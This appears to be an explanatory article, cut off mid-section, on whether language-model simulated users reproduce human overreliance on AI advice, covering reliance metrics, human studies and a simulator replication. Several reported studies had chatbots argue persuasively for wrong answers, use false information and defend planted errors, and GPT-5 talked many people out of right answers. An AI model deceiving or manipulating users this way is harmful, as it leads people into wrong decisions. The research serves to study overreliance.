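# Do language-model simulated users reproduce human overreliance on AI advice?

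## What overreliance is and how a simulated user is compared with a person

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person talking to an AI system. Researchers use simulated users to test AI assistants. The simulated user asks the assistant questions, reads its advice and chooses an answer, which the researchers score as if a person had given it. The score is informative only if the simulated user responds to advice, especially wrong advice, roughly as people do. People often accept wrong advice from an AI, which is called overreliance. If a simulated user accepts wrong advice much more or much less often than people do, its scores will misrepresent how well people and the assistant work together.

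Researchers want simulated users because what they want to test has changed. Most benchmarks score a model's answers to questions with nobody else involved. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and are scored as a pair. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists a human, an interface and a scoring rule as the requirements for such a test. It expresses the pair's performance as $Y = f(K, L)$, where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is the minutes of human time. Researchers can then compare the pair with the person alone, $f(0, L)$, and with the AI alone, $f(K, 0)$.

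The problem is $L$. According to the same page, centaur evaluations remain rare partly because human studies take money and time. The page allows simulated humans in place of people, but says that widely trusted ones do not exist yet.

A single experiment with human participants can cost fairly little. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 online workers at a base pay of $1.28 each, and the median participant finished in under ten minutes. That comes to about $512 in base pay and about 65 hours of participants' time. But crowd workers are cheaper than other kinds of participants. The expense also recurs because, as Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, each new interface or model revision would need new participants. A simulated user can go through the same questions overnight.

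### How a simulated user works

The researcher first gives the simulator a role prompt, which describes the sort of person to play, and then the task, with whatever a human participant would see on the screen. The simulator writes a message, the assistant under test replies, and a program passes the reply back to the simulator and asks for its next message. This repeats for a fixed number of turns or until the simulator ends the conversation. The program then asks the simulator for a final answer and records it.

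*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) compares people who played the board game Othello with an AI assistant to consult against fairly elaborate simulated players. The simulated players were models from several providers, given varied personas and 14 examples of things that people had written. They had tools to view the board, play a move and consult the assistant, and they had to interact with the assistant for five turns. They reproduced some human patterns; for example, direct requests for a solution drew correct answers from the assistant in both groups. But thinking aloud was associated with fewer correct answers for people and more for the simulated players. The simulated players also quoted board coordinates more often, and fewer of their messages did only one thing.

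Wang and Hu repeated a human reliance experiment with language models in place of the participants, using a much simpler design without any conversation. The model sees a question and the opening words of an agent's answer, then chooses either to rely on the agent or to look the answer up. In one version the prompt describes no persona. In another it cycles through eight personas, which combine familiarity with trivia, a habit of checking answers and experience with chat assistants. The last two traits show a general problem with personas, since describing how carefully a user checks things can partly build the result into the prompt.

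### Overreliance and the terms around it

Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe overreliance on language models as the failure of humans to correct erroneous recommendations. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. Both are errors of behavior, which differs from trust because people can follow advice from a source they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure overreliance, whether a person or a language model fills it in.

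Overreliance may stem from automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking and judgment. Complacency is the failure to monitor a system closely because it seems to work. Verification is any step a user takes to check advice before acting on it, such as looking up the answer or redoing the work. Researchers can count verification separately from acceptance of the advice, since a person may check a wrong answer and still accept it, or reject it on a hunch without checking.

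Complacency in particular depends on past experience with the system. Eigner and Händler describe AI-assisted decisions as a cycle in which a person gets a recommendation, decides, sees the outcome and so learns when to trust the system. In Wang and Hu's sampled trials, each decision started a fresh conversation, so a run of good advice could not make the simulator complacent. Many human experiments also omit part of the cycle. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, gave no feedback during the main tasks.

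### The two-stage experiment

To tell whether advice changed a person's answer, experimenters need to know what the person would have answered before seeing it. They therefore usually ask each question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, with an average of 309 participants, and found this sequential design in 20 of them.

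Bo and colleagues give a practical reason for the two-stage design. Crowd workers have no stake in the questions, and if the advice arrives with the question, they may never think about the question themselves, which can artificially inflate overreliance. That is a fair concern about experiments, but many people ask the chatbot first in everyday use, and for them the design may understate overreliance.

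With a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final answer there are eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis tabulate how different schools of measurement classify them. In simplified form:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Judged by advice and final answer only | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out |
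| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. If the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also leaves out these cases.

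The two right-hand columns lead to two measures of overreliance. The plain one is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{advice wrong})$$

The stricter one counts only people who had the right answer and gave it up:

$$P(\text{switch to wrong advice} \mid \text{first answer right})$$

Schemmer and colleagues build their two ratios on the stricter idea. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people rightly change their minds, and relative self-reliance (RSR) how often they rightly refuse to:

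$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on both. When a question has only two options, the strict measure of overreliance is 1 − RSR.

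Their own experiment shows how far apart the two measures can be. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half the advice they saw was wrong. In the group that got advice without explanations, RSR was 71.9%, so when people started with the right answer and got wrong advice, they gave up their answer 28.1% of the time. On their own, they were right 55.5% of the time. If they did equally well on the reviews where the AI was wrong, and never changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, then they already held the wrong answer in 44.5% of those cases and switched to it in another 15.6% (28.1% of the remaining 55.5%). The plain measure, which counts all cases of wrong advice, would therefore put their overreliance at about 60%. Raees and Papangelis give another version in their appendix, which divides the number of right answers that people gave up by all cases of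 initial disagreement, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR in that group as a sign that participants could tell wrong advice from right. This looks too generous, because participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when it was right (the RAIR) and 28.1% when it was wrong (1 − RSR). They mostly kept their first answer in both cases. Bo and colleagues divide RAIR by 1 − RSR, so a value of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The ratio is about 1.05 for this group and about 1.27 with explanations. Bo and colleagues also define overreliance slightly more broadly, counting switches from one wrong option to another in their multiple-choice questions.

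RAIR can be unreliable for a simulated user that gets nearly every question right without advice. On the law-school admission questions that Bo and colleagues used, people got 36.0% right before any advice. A language model that can solve nearly all of them unaided would give very few wrong first answers, so its RAIR would be based on only a handful of cases. It therefore helps to know whether a simulator and a person started from similar first answers before comparing how they treat advice.

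For numerical estimates, such as the number of beans in a jar, accepting is a matter of degree, and researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Someone who guesses 400, receives advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means it replaced the guess. The measure can produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped such outliers. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, so values computed from that formula are not comparable with those from other studies.

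Researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn the weight into a yes or no, and the résult depends heavily on that choice. Bo and colleagues counted reliance in 79.7% of trials when any movement towards the advice was enough, in 60.7% when people had to move more than halfway, and in 32.7% when they had to adopt the advice almost entirely. A high weight is also not necessarily overreliance, because advice that is too low can still improve a guess that was even lower.

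### Four ways to match people

"The simulator behaves like people" can mean several things, including that it accepts wrong advice as often as people do, or that a warning reduces its acceptance by as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 60% of wrong advice from a plain chatbot and 45% when the screen carries a warning. Simulator A accepts 20% and 5%, so it reproduces the 15-point drop but accepts far less wrong advice than people do. Simulator B accepts 53% and 52%, which gives it the same average as people across the two conditions, although the warning has almost no effect on it.

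Simulator A's rates differ from the human rates by an average of 40 percentage points, which is its rate error. But the warning lowers its rate by 15 points, the same drop as in people, so its effect error is zero. Simulator B comes within 7 points of the human rate in both conditions, but the warning lowers its rate by only 1 point, giving an effect error of 14. Both simulators rank the two conditions correctly, which is weak evidence because a random ranking of two conditions would be right half the time.

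Real simulators also match the order of conditions better than the actual rates. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ordered Wang and Hu's 15 conditions much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. But its rates were off by 30.9 points on average, and its differences between subject areas were off by 19.6. These rates measure how often users relied on an answer before seeing all of it, whether the answer was right or wrong, so they don't measure overreliance specifically.

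The spread between people is the hardest to match. An average acceptance rate of 60% for wrong advice could mean that everyone accepts it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always accept it and the rest never do. Bo and colleagues found something closer to the second pattern in the bean-counting task, where weights of advice tended to cluster near no adoption and full adoption, with more near full adoption. Repeated runs of one prompt are not equivalent to a sample of different people, as Wang and Hu acknowledge about their own runs. They also could not have tested the spread, because the human study they replicated released only averages, not individual participants' records.

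How a simulator needs to match people depends on what it is used for. A team with twenty interface designs and the budget to test three on people needs it only to rank the designs correctly. Wang and Hu say that a simulator used for screening must preserve the order of the conditions, while one that replaces the human experiment must also reproduce the distances between them and the overall level. Deciding whether a warning helps enough to justify annoying users requires an accurate effect size. Forecasting how often users will end up with a wrong answer requires accurate rates of accepting advice, measured separately for right and wrong advice. Studying the minority who accept everything, or working out how many participants a human study needs, requires realistic variation between users. Bo and colleagues planned on 100 people per condition after a human pilot, and a simulator with too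 little variation would have suggested fewer.

### Equal agreement, unequal overreliance

Even if a simulated user matches people perfectly on a rate, the comparison can mislead if it uses the wrong rate. The easiest rate to collect is the overall reliance rate, the share of all advice that a user accepts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists a similar measure, the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the system's.

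Suppose an AI assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. People accept 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. The 60% is plausible, since participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) correctly overrode wrong advice in about 40% of cases, though human rates vary with the task. A simulated user accepts all of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. People then accept the advice on 720 + 120 = 840 questions and the simulated user on 800 + 40 = 840, so both agree with the AI on 84% of the questions.

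The final answers also differ in accuracy, assuming that anyone who rejects right advice ends up wrong and anyone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer half the time. People get 720 questions right by accepting right advice and another 40 by rejecting wrong advice, for an accuracy of 76%. The simulator gets 800 and 80, or 88%. It therefore matches people's rate of agreement with the AI exactly, but understates their overreliance by 40 percentage points and overstates the team's accuracy by 12.

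The error also reverses the conclusion of a centaur evaluation. The assistant alone would have scored 80%. With the simulator, users would appear to raise that score by 8 points, when real users lower it by 4.

This pair of numbers is not unusual, either. If $a$ is the share of right advice accepted and $o$ is the share of wrong advice accepted, the reliance rate here is $0.8a + 0.2o$. A reliance rate of 84% is consistent with any overreliance from 20% to 100%, and with team accuracy from 88% down to 64%.

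The more accurate the assistant, the less its reliance rate reflects overreliance, because less of the advice is wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a 40-point difference in overreliance changes the reliance rate by only 2 points. Unless the questions are specially selected, a test with this assistant will also include wrong advice on only one question in twenty, which leaves few chances to observe overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although their classifier was 86% accurate on the task. Bo and colleagues also gave right and wrong advice equally often on the law-school questions. This provides enough wrong advice to measure overreliance, but it makes the adviser much less accurate than the one people would use in practice.

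## How often people accept wrong AI advice and skip checking it

To judge whether a simulated user accepts too much wrong advice, researchers first need to know how much people accept. Published figures vary widely. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced quiz players gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 96% of a group of 24 students accepted a wrong answer that their AI assistant argued for. These students were unsure of their own answers, and the assistant had been right the previous four times. Some of the gap comes from differences in behavior, and some from differences in what the researchers counted.

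### How the advice comes to be wrong

Researchers often arrange the errors themselves to get enough wrong advice to study. Bo and colleagues took two difficult law-school admission questions, each with five options, and used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, to generate advice in advance for right and wrong answers. Participants could read the advice but not reply to it.

Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, chosen partly because people do badly on them. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The researchers assigned the model a side in each conversation and told it to argue for that side as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. Participants read a warning that the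 adviser might not always be correct. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers on longer tasks. They gave 77 people from two universities (average age 22) a chatbot built on GPT-4 and 15 minutes for each task. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, while the chatbot defended a scrambled ranking. They summarized a 700-word article about sneezing, for which the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as a sneeze flushing out cells instead of particulates. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers told the chatbot to stand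 by its claims if challenged.

In the study by Gor and colleagues, the wrong advice came from the AI agents' own mistakes, so the researchers did not have to plant any. The 23 players formed nine teams, and before each round every team picked two agents from a pool that other people had built for the event. The question writers tried to make the questions hard for both people and machines, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On the questions relevant here, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw its two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and finally gave its final answer.

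These methods probably don't produce equally convincing errors. A model instructed to persuade may defend a wrong answer more skillfully than one that has simply made a mistake, so Jones and colleagues' rates may be higher than ordinary chatbots would produce. But even with these instructions, some wrong positions were hard for the model to defend coherently, and before the fourth experiment the researchers dropped the six questions on which it had most often conceded to the participant.

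A fair test of a simulated user would give it the same wrong advice that people saw. This is easy with Bo and colleagues' fixed texts but much harder with conversations, because the assistant's replies depend on what the user writes.

### Acceptance rates

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw AI advice without a warning or other safeguard followed it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and differed from their first answer.

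Jones and colleagues found a similar rate. In the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, students in the first two experiments gave up a right answer 57% of the time when the assistant argued against it. They gave up a wrong answer 84% of the time when it did so, which suggests they could somewhat tell good arguments from bad ones. They had been very confident about these questions. On the questions they were least sure about, which the researchers saved for the last conversation, they followed wrong advice about as often as right advice.

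The fourth experiment used 386 paid online participants instead of students, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. At the end of the experiment, GPT-5 talked people out of a right answer 63% of the time, compared with 33% for participants recruited to give advice through the same chat interface. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. The instructions did not identify the adviser as a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, so its success did not depend on passing as a person.

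The quiz players' 1.7% is not comparable with these rates. Gor and colleagues describe it as a share of all the times the players were right at first, including when the AI agents agreed with them and gave no wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' strict measure would exclude those cases and give a higher figure. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, the players' overreliance rose above 10%.

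Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers in the tournament differed from both AI answers, but this doesn't mean the teams deferred almost totally to the AI. At least one of the two agents was right on 77.6% of the questions, so even a perfect team would have agreed with one of them most of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers.

The strict measure also misses the main way players came to accept wrong AI answers. In about half of the cases (50.7%), players had no answer of their own or little confidence in it. They then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Together, these rates imply that these players accepted a wrong AI answer on about 13% of all questions. This accounts for most of the teams' errors, since 18.3% of all final answers were wrong. Few of these errors count toward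 the 1.7%, because players who don't know the answer have no right answer to give up.

A simulated user built on a strong language model will rarely lack an answer to a quiz question. It could therefore match the players' 1.7% without ever showing the behavior that caused most of their mistakes.

Liu and colleagues' scores are even harder to compare. For the article and the trip, they scored participants by the share of planted errors that appeared in their final text. Someone who wrote a short summary and left out half the facts would get a low score without noticing any errors. For the survival task, they compared each person's ranking with and without the chatbot, then rescaled the difference so that the lowest participant scored 0 and the highest 1. This orders the participants but does not measure the share of wrong advice they accepted. The raw rankings show that the planted advice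 had an effect, since people ranked the items significantly worse with the chatbot than without it.

### What raises and lowers acceptance

Acceptance of wrong advice varies widely with the conditions, so the rates of 56%, 57% and 63% don't establish a human base rate of about 60%. Jones and colleagues showed this variation in their third experiment. They gave 420 students wrong advice about the question that each had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. They varied whether the assistant had been right or wrong in the four earlier rounds, whether students learned the correct answer after each round, and whether the advice came in a conversation or as a single line naming an answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

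| Form of advice | Correct answers shown after each round? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | no | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a bad record cut acceptance in conversations from 67% to 21%. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In the second experiment, the record also made no reliable difference on questions that students were unsure about. Assistants with a good record persuaded them 90% of the time, and assistants with a bad record persuaded them 89% of the time.

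Some earlier experiments with human advisers found that people could recognize a poor adviser without being told the answers. In one, people guessed the dates of historical events, so they could tell when an adviser was off by centuries. Jones and colleagues suggest that it is harder to judge an adviser from a choice between two options, and that a fluent explanation can make a poor answer look reasonable.

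Feedback does not always reduce overreliance, either. After an assistant had been right four times, students accepted its wrong answer 67% of the time if they had seen the earlier answers confirmed, and 38% of the time if they hadn't. These two conditions are the closest in the table to everyday use of a good assistant, which is right many times and then makes a mistake. The more realistic rate depends on how soon users find out whether the advice was good. A programmer may find out in seconds, while someone who asks for career advice may never know.

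The quiz players did get prompt feedback, and they learned from it. When their two agents disagreed, the share of times they picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. They were slower to mute agents that performed badly in another part of the game, where agents could answer on their own. Compared with an ideal strategy that knew the results in advance, 73% of the muting decisions came too late.

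The user's own confidence also makes a large difference. In the earlier experiments, the last question was the one a student was least sure of, and the assistant with a bad record persuaded 89% of students without feedback and 61% with feedback. In the third experiment, the last question was the one they were surest of, and the rates were 48% and 21%. The comparison is imperfect because the advice in the earlier experiments was right for about half the students, but they followed right and wrong advice about equally often. A simulated user that can solve nearly every question is most like these students when they are most confident, and confident people accept much less wrong advice than people who are guessing.

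Changes to the screen have smaller effects. Bo and colleagues compared plain advice with three interventions. One added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. Another colored words red or pink where the model had given them a low probability, with red for those below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%. A third removed the recommended answer and left only the reasoning, so that participants had to work out what the AI was recommending. These were the results on the law-school questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the first answer:

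| Version of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words colored | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 58% |

The colored words and the missing answer reduced acceptance of wrong advice the most. They also made people follow right advice less often, but this drop was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. The researchers doubt that this improvement would last, since people learn to ignore a warning they see every day.

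The results also depended on the task. When participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, no intervention improved that ratio. In this task, leaving out the answer meant that people had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI recommended, and many apparently didn't. If any movement toward the advice counts as following it, they followed bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but also good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. Bo and colleagues explain this with a cost-benefit account from research on AI explanations, in which people ignore an explanation that takes more effort than the task itself. The wording of an answer matters too, and Wang and Hu repeated a human experiment on wording with simulated users.

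A simulator therefore has no single human rate to match. If a simulated user accepted wrong advice 30% of the time in all eight conditions in the first table, its average would equal the human average, and its rate error would be about 16 points. But it would show no effect of feedback, track record or conversation, so a researcher who used it to test whether users learn to avoid a bad assistant would get the wrong answer.

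The human figures are also uncertain. Each condition in that table had between 39 and 61 students, so a rate near 50% could be off by 13 to 16 points in either direction. If a simulator comes within ten points of such a figure, more human data might show that the gap is smaller or larger.

### Checking, in logs and in people's own accounts

How often people verify advice is harder to establish than how often they accept it, partly because most of these experiments discouraged verification. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks while answering the initial questions, and excluded those who admitted using outside sources, including 17 of 486 people in the third experiment. The remaining participants could check the advice only by rethinking the question or questioning the assistant.

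Liu and colleagues let participants use a search engine in the trip-planning task. In all three tasks, a browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers divided these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped windows of similar behavior with a clustering algorithm. They then looked for groups that came mostly from participants with high or low overreliance. Of 154 groups, they kept 54 that held up on separate test data, and 18 of these had clearly high or low overreliance.

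From these they described five patterns:

- When planning the trip, participants with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and often edited what they had pasted.
- Participants with low overreliance tended to read the task page before doing anything else. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
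- In the survival task, participants with high overreliance went back to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked, while those with low overreliance read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
- When summarizing the article, participants with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text. Those with low overreliance made small corrections to particular words and sentences.
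- Some participants with high overreliance stopped for a while in the survival task, then typed and rewrote a question to the chatbot, and ended up accepting its answer anyway.

The last pattern comes from only nine people, but it is the most useful for anyone counting checks in conversation logs. These participants had noticed that something might be wrong. One asked the chatbot about the lack of air on the moon. Another reported explaining why he disagreed and being convinced by its reply. A count of how often users question an answer would record both as careful, but they had taken their doubts to the same chatbot that made the error, and it had been instructed to defend its answer. Looking the answer up elsewhere would have been a much better check.

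The logs are limited evidence because each short window gets the overreliance score of the whole task, so a participant's careful first minute and careless last minute get the same score. People may also have copied and pasted only because the time limit rushed them. A simulated user that only writes messages doesn't scroll or paste, so asking a follow-up question is nearly the only one of the five behaviors it could reproduce.

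Time spent on the advice is another indirect sign of checking, but a weak one. In Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate, but it did not make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad. On the law-school questions, the reminder to verify added the least time and worked best.

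The quiz teams had an easier way to check, because they could compare one AI with the other. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams mentioned when they changed an answer. Teams mentioned agreement between the two agents in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, the agents' explanations in 4.4%, and the agents' confidence scores in 2.2%. Relying on agreement usually worked, but when one agent shared the team's mistake, teams failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time.

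People's reports of their own checking should be kept separate from the findings above. Liu and colleagues asked participants after each task how they had reached their answer. One participant with high overreliance said they had done a "rough review" and found the chatbot's summary basically consistent with the article. In a questionnaire, this person could truthfully have answered that they had checked.

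Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between what students thought of an assistant and how often they followed it. Without feedback, students said that the assistant with a bad record had been wrong more often than the one with a good record (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. With feedback, students rated the bad assistant 5.6 on the same scale, but it still persuaded 61% of them in the last round. Bo and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more often thought better of the advice but did not rely on it more.

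### Whether people with more at stake would defer less

Most of these participants had little reason to care whether they were right. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of at most 26 cents for eight answers, and the average participant earned seven cents. Someone deciding on a medical treatment would presumably be more careful. If so, a simulator that matched paid online workers perfectly would still overstate how much people rely on wrong advice in high-stakes decisions.

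The quiz tournament offers some support for this objection. The players competed in front of other enthusiasts for team prizes of up to $150, and they rarely gave up a right answer. But they were also experts, they discussed every answer with their teammates, and they had two AIs to compare. Any of these could explain the difference. Even with their motivation, they took an AI's answer almost every time they had no confident answer of their own.

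Pay does not seem to explain why participants give up right answers. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, who took part for course credit, gave them up 57% of the time in their first conversation. The paid participants in the fourth experiment did so 63% of the time in their last conversation. The comparison is rough because the model, the questions and the assistant's record all differed, but it gives no sign that online workers are unusually deferential.

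Participants in an experiment may be more careful than usual because they have to answer first and because, as Bo and colleagues point out, they may guess that the study is about reliance. The bonus scheme may have had the opposite effect. It paid for a correct answer before the advice and again for a correct answer after it, so an unsure participant could improve the odds of earning something by giving two different answers. Some of the 56% may have been hedging in this way.

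Higher stakes may instead increase overreliance. Liu and colleagues suggest that in medicine, law or finance, people might defer to an AI to avoid blame if the decision turns out badly. None of these four studies changed the stakes while keeping the people and the task the same, so their results don't show whether higher stakes raise or lower overreliance overall. A researcher who fits a simulator to Bo and colleagues' data can claim to have matched online workers answering reasoning questions for a few cents, but would need new human data before using it to predict what doctors or lawyers do.

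## A human reliance experiment repeated with simulated users

In October 2026, Wang and Hu used simulated users to repeat a trivia game experiment that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had run with people and described in *Rel-A.I.* (2024). None of the models came close to the human reliance rates, with some relying more than people did and others less.

### The original game

Zhou and colleagues studied how people react to the phrases in chatbot answers that express certainty or doubt. Participants saw a question, such as what zazen is in the Japanese Zen tradition, and only the first words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then chose either to use the agent's answer or to look up the answer later, though they never had to look anything up. Using a right answer earned a point, using a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up scored zero. The points did not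 affect pay.

The opening words were strong (such as "Undoubtedly it's..."), moderate (such as "I believe it's..."), or weak (such as "It could be..."). The researchers based them on the phrases that nine chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, produced most often.

Wang and Hu repeated the part of the study that compared subject areas. In the first half of 2024, 50 people in the United States played with five agents, which answered questions on college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Each agent answered 18 questions, using strong wording for four, moderate wording for ten and weak wording for four. Zhou and colleagues published a reliance rate for each combination of subject area and wording strength, 15 in all.

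The wording affected people's reliance much more than the subject did. Depending on the subject, people relied on 83% to 90% of the strongly worded answers, 50% to 60% of the moderate ones and 6% to 15% of the weak ones. They relied on the two mathematical agents somewhat more often than on the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. Another possible reason is that few people expect to understand what they would find if they looked up a question about polynomials. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

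### Rebuilding the trials

Zhou and colleagues printed the 90 questions, but they did not release individual participants' choices or say which wording went with which question. Wang and Hu therefore kept the split of four, ten and four and randomly assigned the questions to the three strengths 48 times. That gave each model 4,320 trials without a persona, and they ran another 4,320 with personas. In each trial, the model received the agent's subject, the question and the opening words, and had to reply RELY or LOOK_UP.

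They ran these trials on four small open models from 2024: Qwen2.5 in versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Phi-3.5-mini. The smaller Qwen model chose to look up the answer every time. The table compares the other three models, run without personas, with people on two of the subjects.

| Subject and wording | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
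| Mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 5.2% | 9.9% | 94.8% |
| Mathematics, moderate | 58.5% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 7.8% | 26.0% | 85.8% |
| Law, moderate | 49.6% | 5.2% | 15.0% | 87.8% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

Simulated users relied on AI too much when run on Phi and too little when run on Qwen, so there is no general bias that a researcher could subtract. The models all tended towards extremes, which is common in simulated participants. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) found that simulated people's responses varied 20 to 300 times less than real people's and clustered more at the extremes.

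When the agent used strong wording, Phi's reliance was within five points of people's on both subjects. Testing only that wording would make Phi look accurate, but when the agent sounded unsure, people nearly stopped relying on it and Phi mostly continued. Mistral 7B relied more on the law agent than on the mathematics agent, while people did the opposite.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the two set-ups. In the human game, looking up an answer never earned a point, while using the agent's answer gained points on average if it was more likely right than wrong. Wang and Hu's description of their prompt does not mention points. Without points, there is little reason to use the agent's answer instead of looking it up. This might explain the low rates of Qwen and Mistral 7B, but not the high rates of Phi, which had the same task.

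People could also compare each phrase with what the agent had said before. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied on the same moderate phrases about five percentage points less often when the agent usually sounded confident than when it usually sounded unsure. Wang and Hu gave their simulators each phrase in a new conversation, so the simulators had no earlier phrases to compare it with.

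### Reading probabilities instead of replies

A one-word reply does not show how close the decision was. In a second protocol, Wang and Hu therefore asked the model to choose between options A and B, and read off the probability that it gave to each letter as its next word. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. Because models often favor a letter or a position whatever it stands for, they asked everything twice, first with A for relying and then with B for relying, and averaged the results:

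$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(A)+p_1(B)} + \frac{p_2(B)}{p_2(A)+p_2(B)}\right]$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities under the first and second order. The 90 questions, three strengths of wording and two orders gave only 540 prompts per model. Wang and Hu reran Qwen 7B and added three larger models: Qwen 32B, Qwen 72B and Mistral Small.

Swapping the order of the options changed each model's 15 rates by 4.1 to 8.2 points on average, and one of Qwen 32B's rates by 24.8 points. This arbitrary choice affected the models about as much as the subject affected people, who relied on the mathematics agent 7 to 9 points more often than on the law agent. Averaging the two orders cancels the effect of order, but other details of the set-up also affect the results. When the researchers grouped the prompts differently for processing, Qwen 7B's probability for an identical prompt changed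 by as much as 21.5 points, although none of its 15 rates changed by more than 2.

Whether Qwen 7B relied more on strongly worded answers about world religion or about mathematics depended on the protocol. When it replied in words, it relied on them 30.2% of the time for world religion and 5.2% of the time for mathematics. With the lettered options, the rates were 0.4% and 37.1%. Wang and Hu changed several things between the protocols, including the exact phrases, so they can't tell what caused the reversal. A designer could reasonably build a simulated user with either protocol, but would reach opposite conclusions about which subject people defer on more, depending on which one they chose.

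### How large the errors are

Let $H_{de}$ be the human reliance rate for subject $d$ and wording $e$, and $R_{de}$ the simulated one. The rate error is the average gap over the 15 rates:

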